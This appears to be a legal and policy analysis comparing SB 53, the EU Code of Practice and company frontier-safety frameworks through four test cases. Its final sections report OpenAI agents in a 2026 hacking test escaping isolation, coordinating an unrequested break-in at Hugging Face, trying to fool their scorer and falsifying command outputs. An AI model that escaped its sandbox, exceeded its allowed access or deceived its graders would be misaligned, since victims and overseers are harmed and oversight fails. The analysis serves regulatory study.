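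Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes one set on safety and another on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the safety set went to about ten companies. She also said that Chinese companies had received requests and that the Commission had sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. None of these accounts mentions questions about risk scenarios. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation of the model.

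The requests came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to both. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen may have been referring to the August requests, since the topics she listed match theirs, although some outlets described this as a new investigation.

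Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission rejects this. One of its officials, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules don't apply inside the test environment but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

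The Code is clearer than the Act about models still in development. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. They also agree to isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both made these promises, so neither can easily argue that the chapter doesn't apply to a model in testing. But the Code is voluntary, and the full assessment isn't due until just before a model goes on the market. Earlier in development, lighter and often automated tests at points the developer chooses can be enough. Whether the AI Office could fine a company over a model it never sold depends on the Act.

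The incidents should already have changed the developers' scenarios. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test. Measure 2.1 covers incidents with similar models, so every signatory with a model of comparable ability now has reason to write a scenario in which the model attacks outsiders while its developer is testing it. A developer that leaves this scenario out would have trouble calling its list of scenarios appropriate.

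The AI Office may lack the means to check. It has about 125 staff, and Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, told AFP that this is nowhere near enough. AFP also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

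## California's SB 53: a legal definition of catastrophic risk

The EU Code leaves each developer to judge which harms are significant, whereas California's SB 53 includes numerical thresholds in its definition of "catastrophic risk" (section 22757.11(c)): more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Most of the statute's safety duties depend on this definition. It determines which risks a developer's framework must address, which assessments the developer must summarise, and which dangers its safety staff can report with legal protection.

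### Five conditions

The official text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), puts the main definition in one long sentence. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets five conditions:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A developer would "materially contribute" to the harm by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.
3. The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
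4. The harm arises from "a single incident".
5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits one of several listed acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

In law, "foreseeable" usually covers what a reasonable developer could have anticipated, so a company gains little by not looking for risks. "Material" is harder to apply because the statute sets no minimum probability. If one developer estimates the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 10,000, neither can tell from the text whether the risk is material.

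The second condition can cover theft. If someone steals a model's weights from a badly protected server and uses them in an attack, the way the developer stored the weights may have contributed to the harm. "Materially contribute" is also easier to satisfy than Meta's former standard, "uniquely enable". A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 2 to 10 per cent probably contributes materially, even though the attacker might have succeeded without it.

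For harm to people, SB 53 sets the minimum at more than 50 killed or seriously injured. Summaries often shorten this to 50 deaths, as does the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September. A gas attack that seriously injured 51 people would meet the minimum even if nobody died. The committee also notes that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

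The statute doesn't define an incident, so a court would have to decide whether the earlier campaign against forty hospitals, which killed 80 people, was one incident or forty. The campaign would look more like a single incident if the man had started all the attacks with one command than if he had spent six months choosing hospitals one by one.

### No named threat actor

None of the five conditions specifies who would cause the harm. The weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Expert-level" describes the assistance, so the recipient could be a student, a virologist or a foreign government's laboratory.

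Although the definition doesn't mention novices, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, cited evidence about them. A press release on the California Senate website quotes a report by a working group of experts, which found growing evidence of weapons risks "for novices".

The statute can therefore cover people whom company thresholds miss, such as experienced virologists who use a model to produce a known pathogen faster. The model could pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if its help is expert-level and contributes materially to the harm.

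The same wording may leave out simpler help. Suppose a novice keeps failing because of a mistake that any laboratory technician could correct. A model that points out the mistake removes the obstacle, but a developer could argue that the advice wasn't expert-level.

A developer still has to choose a threat actor to apply the definition. Whether a model contributes "materially" depends on what the attacker could do without it, and advice that is decisive for a student can be useless to a specialist. SB 53 leaves that choice to the developer and doesn't require it to publish its choice.

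At the bill's last committee hearing, Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked whether people who wanted to do such harm would care about the law. Wiener replied that developers can design models to be harder to use for terrible purposes (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). SB 53 places its duties on the company that supplies the model, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's cooperation.

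### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The second kind of conduct covers cyberattacks and the crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft, when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the statute, that phrase comes before both the cyberattacks and the crimes, so it limits both. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reads the clause the same way, referring to an "autonomous cyberattack" in its summary in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

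A cyberattack therefore falls outside this clause if a person stays in charge of it. Suppose a gang has a model write ransomware, then chooses a hospital, launches the attack and negotiates the ransom itself, and 60 patients die. The risk of such an attack isn't catastrophic under this clause, even if the gang couldn't have carried it out without the model. The same 60 deaths would probably count if the gang had given the model one instruction and left it to do everything else without supervision.

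Many real attacks fall between these two. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, a human spent a few minutes approving attacks that Claude had spent hours preparing. The statute doesn't define "meaningful" oversight. A sensible test would be whether the person understood enough to stop or redirect the model. GTG-1002's operators probably met that test, so a similar campaign would fall outside the clause however much damage it did.

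The limit can be defended on the basis of marginal risk, which the Assembly committee uses as the basis for the definition. Marginal risk means risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines. Criminals directed their own hacking tools long before frontier models existed, but the committee argues that these models could commit crimes in new ways because they can operate with little or no human prompting.

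But a model that lets three amateurs do the work of a skilled team also adds risk that search engines didn't. The committee itself explains that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, whereas a model can now write the code. At the September hearing, Wiener likewise described models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid". Both examples include help for human attackers, which the clause leaves out.

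The third kind of conduct, evading control, does not require a human threat actor. The other conditions still apply, so a model that nobody can switch off poses a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably cause harm on the required scale. The EU Code's entry for loss of control does not specify any such harm.

The clause on evading the developer's control most naturally covers only cases where the model itself does the evading, because the clause lists things a model does. When a user tricks a model into helping him, it is the user who has got round the developer's rules. Someone might still argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control, since it ignores the developer's rules while obeying the user. That reading would bring many human-directed cyberattacks back into the definition.

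Harmful manipulation, the fourth specified risk in the EU Code, isn't on California's list. The definition wouldn't cover a model that swung an election with false stories, though it could cover one that defrauded people on its own, because the list includes theft by false pretence.

### A baseline written into law

The most important of the definition's three exclusions covers information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". If a model only repeats what an attacker could read in a library, the resulting risk isn't catastrophic under SB 53. This exclusion sets a legal baseline, but only for information.

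The exclusion applies only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model". SB 53 defines foundation models as broadly trained, general-purpose models, whatever their size. A developer therefore can't qualify by showing that a rival's chatbot, or a small model that anyone can download, gives the same answer. This keeps the baseline from rising with each new AI release.

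Under the second condition, a developer could still claim that its model didn't "materially contribute" to an attack because the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. The statute leaves open whether that argument is valid.

SB 53's baseline can also change over time, because it is whatever is publicly accessible at the time, whereas OpenAI's main baseline is the tools of 2021. If a journal publishes a dangerous method tomorrow, a model that only repeats it will fall within the exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, because the source could be the website or the model that wrote the text. This question will matter more as people publish more AI-generated material.

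The words "substantially similar form" limit the exclusion. For example, a plan that a model assembles from public facts scattered across forty scientific papers is unlikely to qualify if the plan itself isn't public. The Assembly committee similarly contrasts a search engine that finds information about pathogens with a model that synthesises it and guides the user. Troubleshooting is also unlikely to qualify, because no public source diagnoses a particular person's failed experiment.

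The second exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government. It is the only part of the definition that depends on who is acting. Foreign governments and California's own agencies have no such exemption.

The third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the second condition already requires a material contribution. It may still reassure a developer whose model summarises patients' notes in a hospital where separate, faulty software gives out the wrong doses.

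### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its most extensive duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. The closest to threat modelling is how it defines and assesses thresholds for whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include safeguards, outside assessment, protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

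When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. For models it uses internally, it sends summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public doesn't see them.

None of these provisions mentions a threat model or requires a risk scenario. A developer could publish a threshold such as "80 per cent on our virology test" and describe how it runs the test, without saying who might misuse the model. Explaining why 80 per cent is dangerous would be hard without some account of an actor and a pathway, but the developer could leave that account unpublished. A signatory to the EU Code has to write the scenario, model the pathway and report the results to the AI Office.

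Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 doesn't prohibit developers from releasing a dangerous model. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened the working group whose report shaped SB 53. The July 2025 version of the new bill would have required developers to explain any decision to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The final statute only requires them to describe how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model.

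### From 100 people to 50

In July 2025, the bill's casualty threshold was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. Much else in the definition also changed after that version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Part of the definition | July 2025 bill | Final statute | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 | Wider |
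| How to count the harm | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" | Narrower |
| Cyberattacks | "Conduct or assist in" one | Only without meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
| Other crimes by a model | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight | Narrower |
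| Publicly accessible information | No exclusion | Excluded | Narrower |

The lower minimum widened the definition, though most of the other changes narrowed it. If a model acting alone attacked one hospital and 60 patients died, the final statute would cover the attack, but the July bill would not have. If it attacked forty hospitals over several months and three patients died at each, the 120 deaths would have met the July minimum as a single course of conduct. They would meet the final minimum only if the whole campaign counted as one incident.

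The number changed before the committee's hearing on 11 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September version, already gives it as 50. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists amendments on 17 July and 2 September, so one of those must have changed the number.

Neither the floor analysis nor the committee's September analysis gives a reason for the lower number, and nobody explained it at the September hearing. In July the committee had written that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured", a sentence its September analysis omits. The September analysis also lists the main amendments since July as concessions to the bill's opponents. The lower minimum isn't on that list, and it is hardly a concession to them. Legislators may have accepted it in return for the narrower clauses.

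The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7, the Senate approved the amended version 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### Too vague or too narrow

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition "vague and overreaching". In a statement quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, it argued that whistleblowers and regulators could interpret the definition as they liked. It also objected that companies might be investigated for what a model could enable rather than what it had done.

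Parts of this criticism don't fit the bill as amended. For instance, the association objects to the phrase "materially likely", but the July and final definitions refer to a "foreseeable and material risk". A law meant to prevent disasters also has to consider harm that a model could cause but hasn't yet. But the association is right that much depends on judgement. The statute doesn't define "expert-level", "meaningful" or "serious injury", and reasonable people could disagree about what each means.

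This vagueness is less of a problem for developers than it would be under a law that banned models. A developer that isn't sure whether a risk counts can assess it and publish a summary. The ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that SB 53 requires companies to be open about their own methods instead of prescribing technical standards. But vague terms also make it easier for a developer that would prefer not to assess a risk to claim that the risk isn't material.

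Three other business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that the bill covered too few developers. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build powerful models. Wiener replied at the hearing that start-ups lack the resources of Google or OpenAI and should have simpler duties. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law.

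The business groups' objection is reasonable, because a developer's revenue doesn't matter to an attacker. The definition is similarly limited to frontier models, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can't pose a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53, however much it helps someone build a weapon.

The minimum harm also excludes smaller tragedies. Wiener told the hearing that models had tried to get children to kill themselves and said this "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions, but a single death doesn't meet the minimum. A law aimed at large disasters can reasonably leave such cases to other laws, if those laws exist.

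Leaving out human-directed cyberattacks is harder to justify. Anthropic has published more evidence on them than on any other kind of misuse, and they could kill as many people as autonomous attacks. The Legislature could restore the words "or assist in" from the July bill and keep the same minimum harm. Until then, developers choose whether to cover these attacks. OpenAI's cyber thresholds apply whether or not a human is supervising, and Anthropic's compliance framework also covers cyber offence.

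### Enforcement and incident reports

The Attorney General enforces the statute. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The three business groups called even $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. A single $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, so bad publicity might deter it more.

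Developers publish their frameworks on their own websites. The minimum harm in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the statute's figures.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

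- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July bill would have counted any theft of model weights. Under the final wording, a foreign intelligence agency could steal a frontier model and the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until someone was hurt. The EU Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

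The 2026 incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems during tests might not have qualified either. Unless someone was hurt or the damage was enormous, such an incident has to meet the fourth description, which requires the model to deceive its own developer, and a model can break into another company's systems without doing that.

According to AGORA's copy of the statute, from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will report annually on incidents and the Attorney General will report annually on whistleblowers. These reports will combine cases and omit names, so they won't show which developer had which incident. The individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

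By that date, the Department of Technology must also recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers. The definition of "catastrophic risk" isn't among those it must review, so the annual review doesn't have to consider whether the minimum of 50 people or the cyberattack clause still makes sense.

The Assembly committee compared SB 53 with the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, and found that the two bills defined risks and incidents in similar ways. New York's bill allowed 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated ones. It didn't require a transparency report for each released model. New York finalised the act in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New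 York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

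## Four test cases read under each document

A document covers a case if its wording would make a developer assess the risk or add safeguards because of that case. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on how the EU Code or SB 53 applies to any of these four cases, so the readings of both are unconfirmed. The Google DeepMind readings mostly use version 3.0 of its framework, and the Meta readings use the framework that Meta replaced in April 2026. Readings of the current texts could differ.

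### A gang directs a cyberattack

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from the customers of a large software supplier. It uses a model to look for flaws in the supplier's products and write code to exploit them. Every evening the group's leaders read the results and choose the next victims. The attack causes $3 billion in damage, and nobody is hurt.

The damage is three times the minimum in SB 53, but on the most natural reading the attack isn't a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and these leaders supervise it daily.

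Even without that supervision, the amount of damage might be too low. The statute counts damage to property, which can be tangible or intangible according to AGORA's copy. Destroyed data could therefore qualify, but it is less clear that lost sales would. If $2.2 billion of the damage was sales lost while the victims' systems were down, excluding it would leave $800 million, which is below the minimum.

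The EU Code covers the attack whether or not anyone supervises the model, because its entry on cyber offence refers to "malicious actors" who use a model. The entry is limited to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", but an attack that uses newly found flaws to reach a supplier's many customers should count as both large-scale and sophisticated.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leads to the same answer for a different reason. The gang's $3 billion of damage falls far short of the "hundreds of billions" that OpenAI counts as severe, but the cyber threshold depends on what a model can do. A model that "removes existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks is High regardless of how much damage this gang does. The damage also exceeds the $1 billion minimum in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

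Google DeepMind's cyber level also doesn't specify an attacker. Its phrase "severe scale" could refer to the attack's $3 billion in damage or to the expected damage that the model adds. If the model raised the yearly chance of this attack from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, expected damage would rise by only $60 million a year.

Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes included the automated takeover of a well-protected company network. A gang that chooses its targets every evening has automated only part of the work, so it is unclear whether its attack fits that description.

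Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold, so it doesn't cover the case, though the company's Frontier Compliance Framework does address cyber offence.

### A specialist saves months

A chemist already knows how to make a known chemical weapon. Each attempt takes him a year and has a 30 per cent chance of success, and he expects the police to find him after two years. A model teaches him nothing he couldn't have worked out himself, but with its help each attempt takes six months. He can now make four attempts instead of two, so his chance of succeeding at least once rises from 51 to 76 per cent, if the attempts are independent.

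Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons thresholds don't cover him. He is too well trained for the lower thresholds, and the higher ones require a novel weapon, which his is not. The thresholds also leave out experienced virologists working on a known pathogen, for the same reasons.

OpenAI's exclusion of the chemist is harder to justify under its own "net new" criterion, which takes the attacker's costs into account. A chemist who needs half the time has lower costs, so his attack could count as net new, but the High threshold excludes it because it covers only "novice" actors. The *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model that gives experts "minor uplift" in the lowest tier, but raising the chance of an attack by half is more than minor uplift.

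Google DeepMind's weapons level defines the actor by resources rather than training, so it could fit a chemist on a small budget. As in the cyber case, it is unclear whether the harm would qualify, because few chemists would attempt this and the added expected harm could be small. Meta's "uniquely enable" test would exclude him because he might have succeeded anyway, but its weaker test of significant uplift might not.

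The EU Code leaves the same doubt here as with the state weapons programme. The model meets neither the barrier test nor the impact test, but the phrase "risks from enabling" attacks might still include him. The Code's rule for doubtful cases favours that reading, because under it the probability of harm matters, and that probability has risen by half. Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed with existing data. This case fits that description well, because the main published trials tested novices and provide little evidence of how much time experts save.

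SB 53 doesn't mention the attacker's skill. If the model's advice is "expert-level", the remaining question is whether it would "materially contribute" to the deaths. A developer could argue that it wouldn't, because the chemist was already more likely than not to succeed. It could also rely on the exclusion for public information, since much about a known weapon may be in print, but the exclusion is unlikely to cover troubleshooting.

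### A campaign manipulates millions of voters

Suppose a foreign government has a model hold private conversations with ten million voters. The model poses as a neighbour who shares their worries and persuades many of them to stay home on election day.

The EU Code covers this campaign most clearly, because its entry on harmful manipulation refers to "large populations". The Code doesn't require the campaign to kill anyone or cause a minimum amount of financial damage.

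Google DeepMind's manipulation level also appears to cover it. An election is hard to exclude from "high stakes contexts", although the word "identified" before that phrase lets the company choose which contexts to consider. A weaker campaign might not be covered. Changing the behaviour of only one voter in 200 would still affect 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But the level requires a model that can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviours, and a company could argue that such a small effect on the average voter isn't substantial. The Code's wording, which concerns the population, covers that campaign better.

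OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not cover this case. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company addresses persuasion elsewhere, including through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave) and investigations into influence operations. The campaign arguably meets OpenAI's criterion of "instantaneous or irremediable" harm, because a country can rarely rerun an election, but it would not meet the severity criterion unless it led to thousands of deaths or enormous economic damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes election interference, but without capability tiers.

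Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation. Anthropic says it addresses concerns outside that policy through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. It still has to assess manipulation risk under the EU Code, which it has signed. Meta's framework also omits manipulation. Its list included large-scale scams, but only because of the economic damage they cause.

SB 53 is the furthest from covering this case, because deceiving voters isn't among the model behaviors listed in its definition of catastrophic risk. Even if one of the model's false stories set off a riot that killed 60 people, the case would probably still fall outside that definition.

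### Agents attack a company nobody told them to attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack when run as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of the agents broke into the hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned a shared software service into a message board and then used it to get online. They entered Hugging Face's systems by combining login details that its users had left exposed with previously unknown flaws. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran with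 reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure everything they could do.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents coordinated the others and assigned them tasks.

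Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the software, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag.

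Wijk and colleagues at METR infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, than to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to cheating by looking up solutions, which it calls a primary driver, but also describes the agents' concern with the scorer. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because most agents already had a flag and many had concluded that their task was impossible. OpenAI hadn't installed the check the agents were worried about, so those with a flag could have submitted it and received full marks.

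According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a product. In the process, they used an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies. OpenAI describes harm to systems and data, and reports no injuries or financial total.

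The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" for much of the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but the investigators report that it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The count of agents is fairly reliable because it comes from a copy of the message board. The motive is less certain because the evidence for it is what the agents wrote while working.

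### How the documents treat the July incident

The EU Code's entry on loss of control appears to cover this attack. It applies when people can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the "or" means that one failure is enough. OpenAI stopped the agents once it noticed them, but it hadn't reliably directed them.

The incident also shows why the Code calls for developers to look beyond the model itself. Samwald and colleagues include the software a model may work with and the computing power available to it. A test of one agent with no shared service and a small budget would have missed what 1,200 agents did together. Under Measure 1.3, a developer may also have to reassess its whole framework after a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model.

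The agents' conduct probably qualifies under SB 53 because it lacked meaningful human oversight. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company didn't know about the breach until a week later, and nobody approved the attack. Staff had reviewed an earlier episode, which could be cited as oversight, but that review didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents also broke out of their isolation, which fits the law's separate clause on evading the developer's control.

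As far as the published accounts show, the attack did too little harm to meet SB 53's threshold. But the law's definition covers risk, so a developer also has to ask whether a similar attack could do more than $1 billion of damage. After July, such an attack is hard to call unforeseeable, though whether the risk is also "material" remains open.

A separate question is whether SB 53's duty to report deceptive models applies. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the output of some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, in small tests of a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts the investigators read. The duty's exemption for tests may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception.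 But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a court might not count automated scoring as monitoring by the developer. The duty also applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

It is less clear how the company frameworks apply to this incident. OpenAI's cyber thresholds can apply to a model that attacks without instructions, but at the High threshold, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. Running tens of thousands of agents is large-scale, but a test may not count as deployment. Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards describe the incident more closely, but OpenAI lists both only as Research Categories.

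Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Breaking into Hugging Face doesn't obviously do that. However, one near-term example Anthropic gives is models manipulating the evidence used to assess their safety, and the falsified outputs were a crude version of this. A model that behaved this way with wide access inside an AI company might cross the threshold, regardless of its effect on outsiders.

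Google DeepMind's cyber level covers misuse, and nobody misused these models. Its separate misalignment provisions fit better, but the company's thresholds mark a heightened risk of severe harm, and it is unclear whether an incident like this one shows such a risk. Meta's old framework probably covers the case, because it listed the automated takeover of a well-protected network, regardless of who wanted it. The agents compromised only parts of Hugging Face, but OpenAI describes the systems they attacked as "hardened production environments".

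### Whether a model can be a threat actor

Definitions of a threat actor usually refer to a person, a group or a state. The July agents were none of these, but most of the properties used to describe a threat actor apply to them. They had skill, a budget of computing power, and access to a shared service and exposed passwords. OpenAI says they behaved in ways "observed in coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors".

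A defender also has little reason to care whether an attacker is human. Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Some of the documents already treat models as potential attackers. Anthropic plans to watch for worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", and the EU Code includes models among possible insider threats.

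A threat model has to specify what an attacker is aiming for, but that aim doesn't have to be harm. An extortionist, for example, may wish his victims no harm beyond the loss of their money. This answers the most common objection, which is that a model has no hostile intent. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and a Hugging Face employee who helped to write its account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An analyst can still predict a good deal from the fact that the agents were pursuing a passing score and continued even though some of their written reasoning described the attack as outside the task and unauthorised.

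It is also hard to decide whether the actor would be one agent, the 700 that attacked, or the model that most of them ran on. Copies of similar models share the same weaknesses and tend to produce the same ideas, so 700 of them aren't comparable to 700 criminals. RAND's categories would be difficult to apply because they depend partly on the number of people and their experience.

More seriously, the term may shift attention away from the developer. OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, reduced their safeguards and missed early warnings. It could also have prevented the attack by means that don't work on criminals, such as changing how it trained the model. A threat model that listed only "the agents" as the actor would leave out the people best able to prevent such an attack.

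OpenAI reserves "threat actors" for outsiders, who it expects will copy this kind of attack and use it deliberately. This separates deliberate attacks by outsiders from the July incident, but it could leave a threat model of that incident without an actor, and an analyst might then drop the scenario. It is better to count an AI model as the threat actor whenever it chooses the steps that lead to harm, and to record separately who built it, who gave it access and who could have stopped it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's broader term, "threat source", can include an AI model with less suggestion of malice.

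The choice of term makes little difference under SB 53 or OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which don't specify an attacker. It matters more when a developer writes its own scenarios, because a form with fields for the attacker's education and budget tends to produce scenarios about people.

### The readings side by side

Words in quotation marks come from the documents. The others paraphrase them or note a missing provision.

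| Document | 1. Gang directs a cyberattack | 2. Specialist saves months | 3. Campaign manipulates voters | 4. Agents attack unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Not covered: no cyber threshold | Not covered: "basic technical backgrounds"; novel weapons | Not covered: no manipulation threshold | Unclear: "later global catastrophe" |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Covered: "removes existing bottlenecks" | Not covered: "novice"; novel threat | Not covered: persuasion handled elsewhere | Unclear: large-scale internal deployment |
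| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Unclear: "severe scale" | Unclear: "severe scale" | Covered: "high stakes contexts" | Unclear: severe harm |
| Meta, original *Frontier AI Framework* | Unclear: automated takeover | Unclear: significant uplift | Not covered: no such outcome listed | Covered: automated takeover |
| EU *Code of Practice* (all unconfirmed) | Covered: "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Unclear: "enabling" | Covered: "large populations" | Covered: "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" |
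| SB 53 (all unconfirmed) | Not covered: "no meaningful human oversight" | Unclear: "materially contribute" | Not covered: "any of the following" | Unclear: "foreseeable and material risk" |
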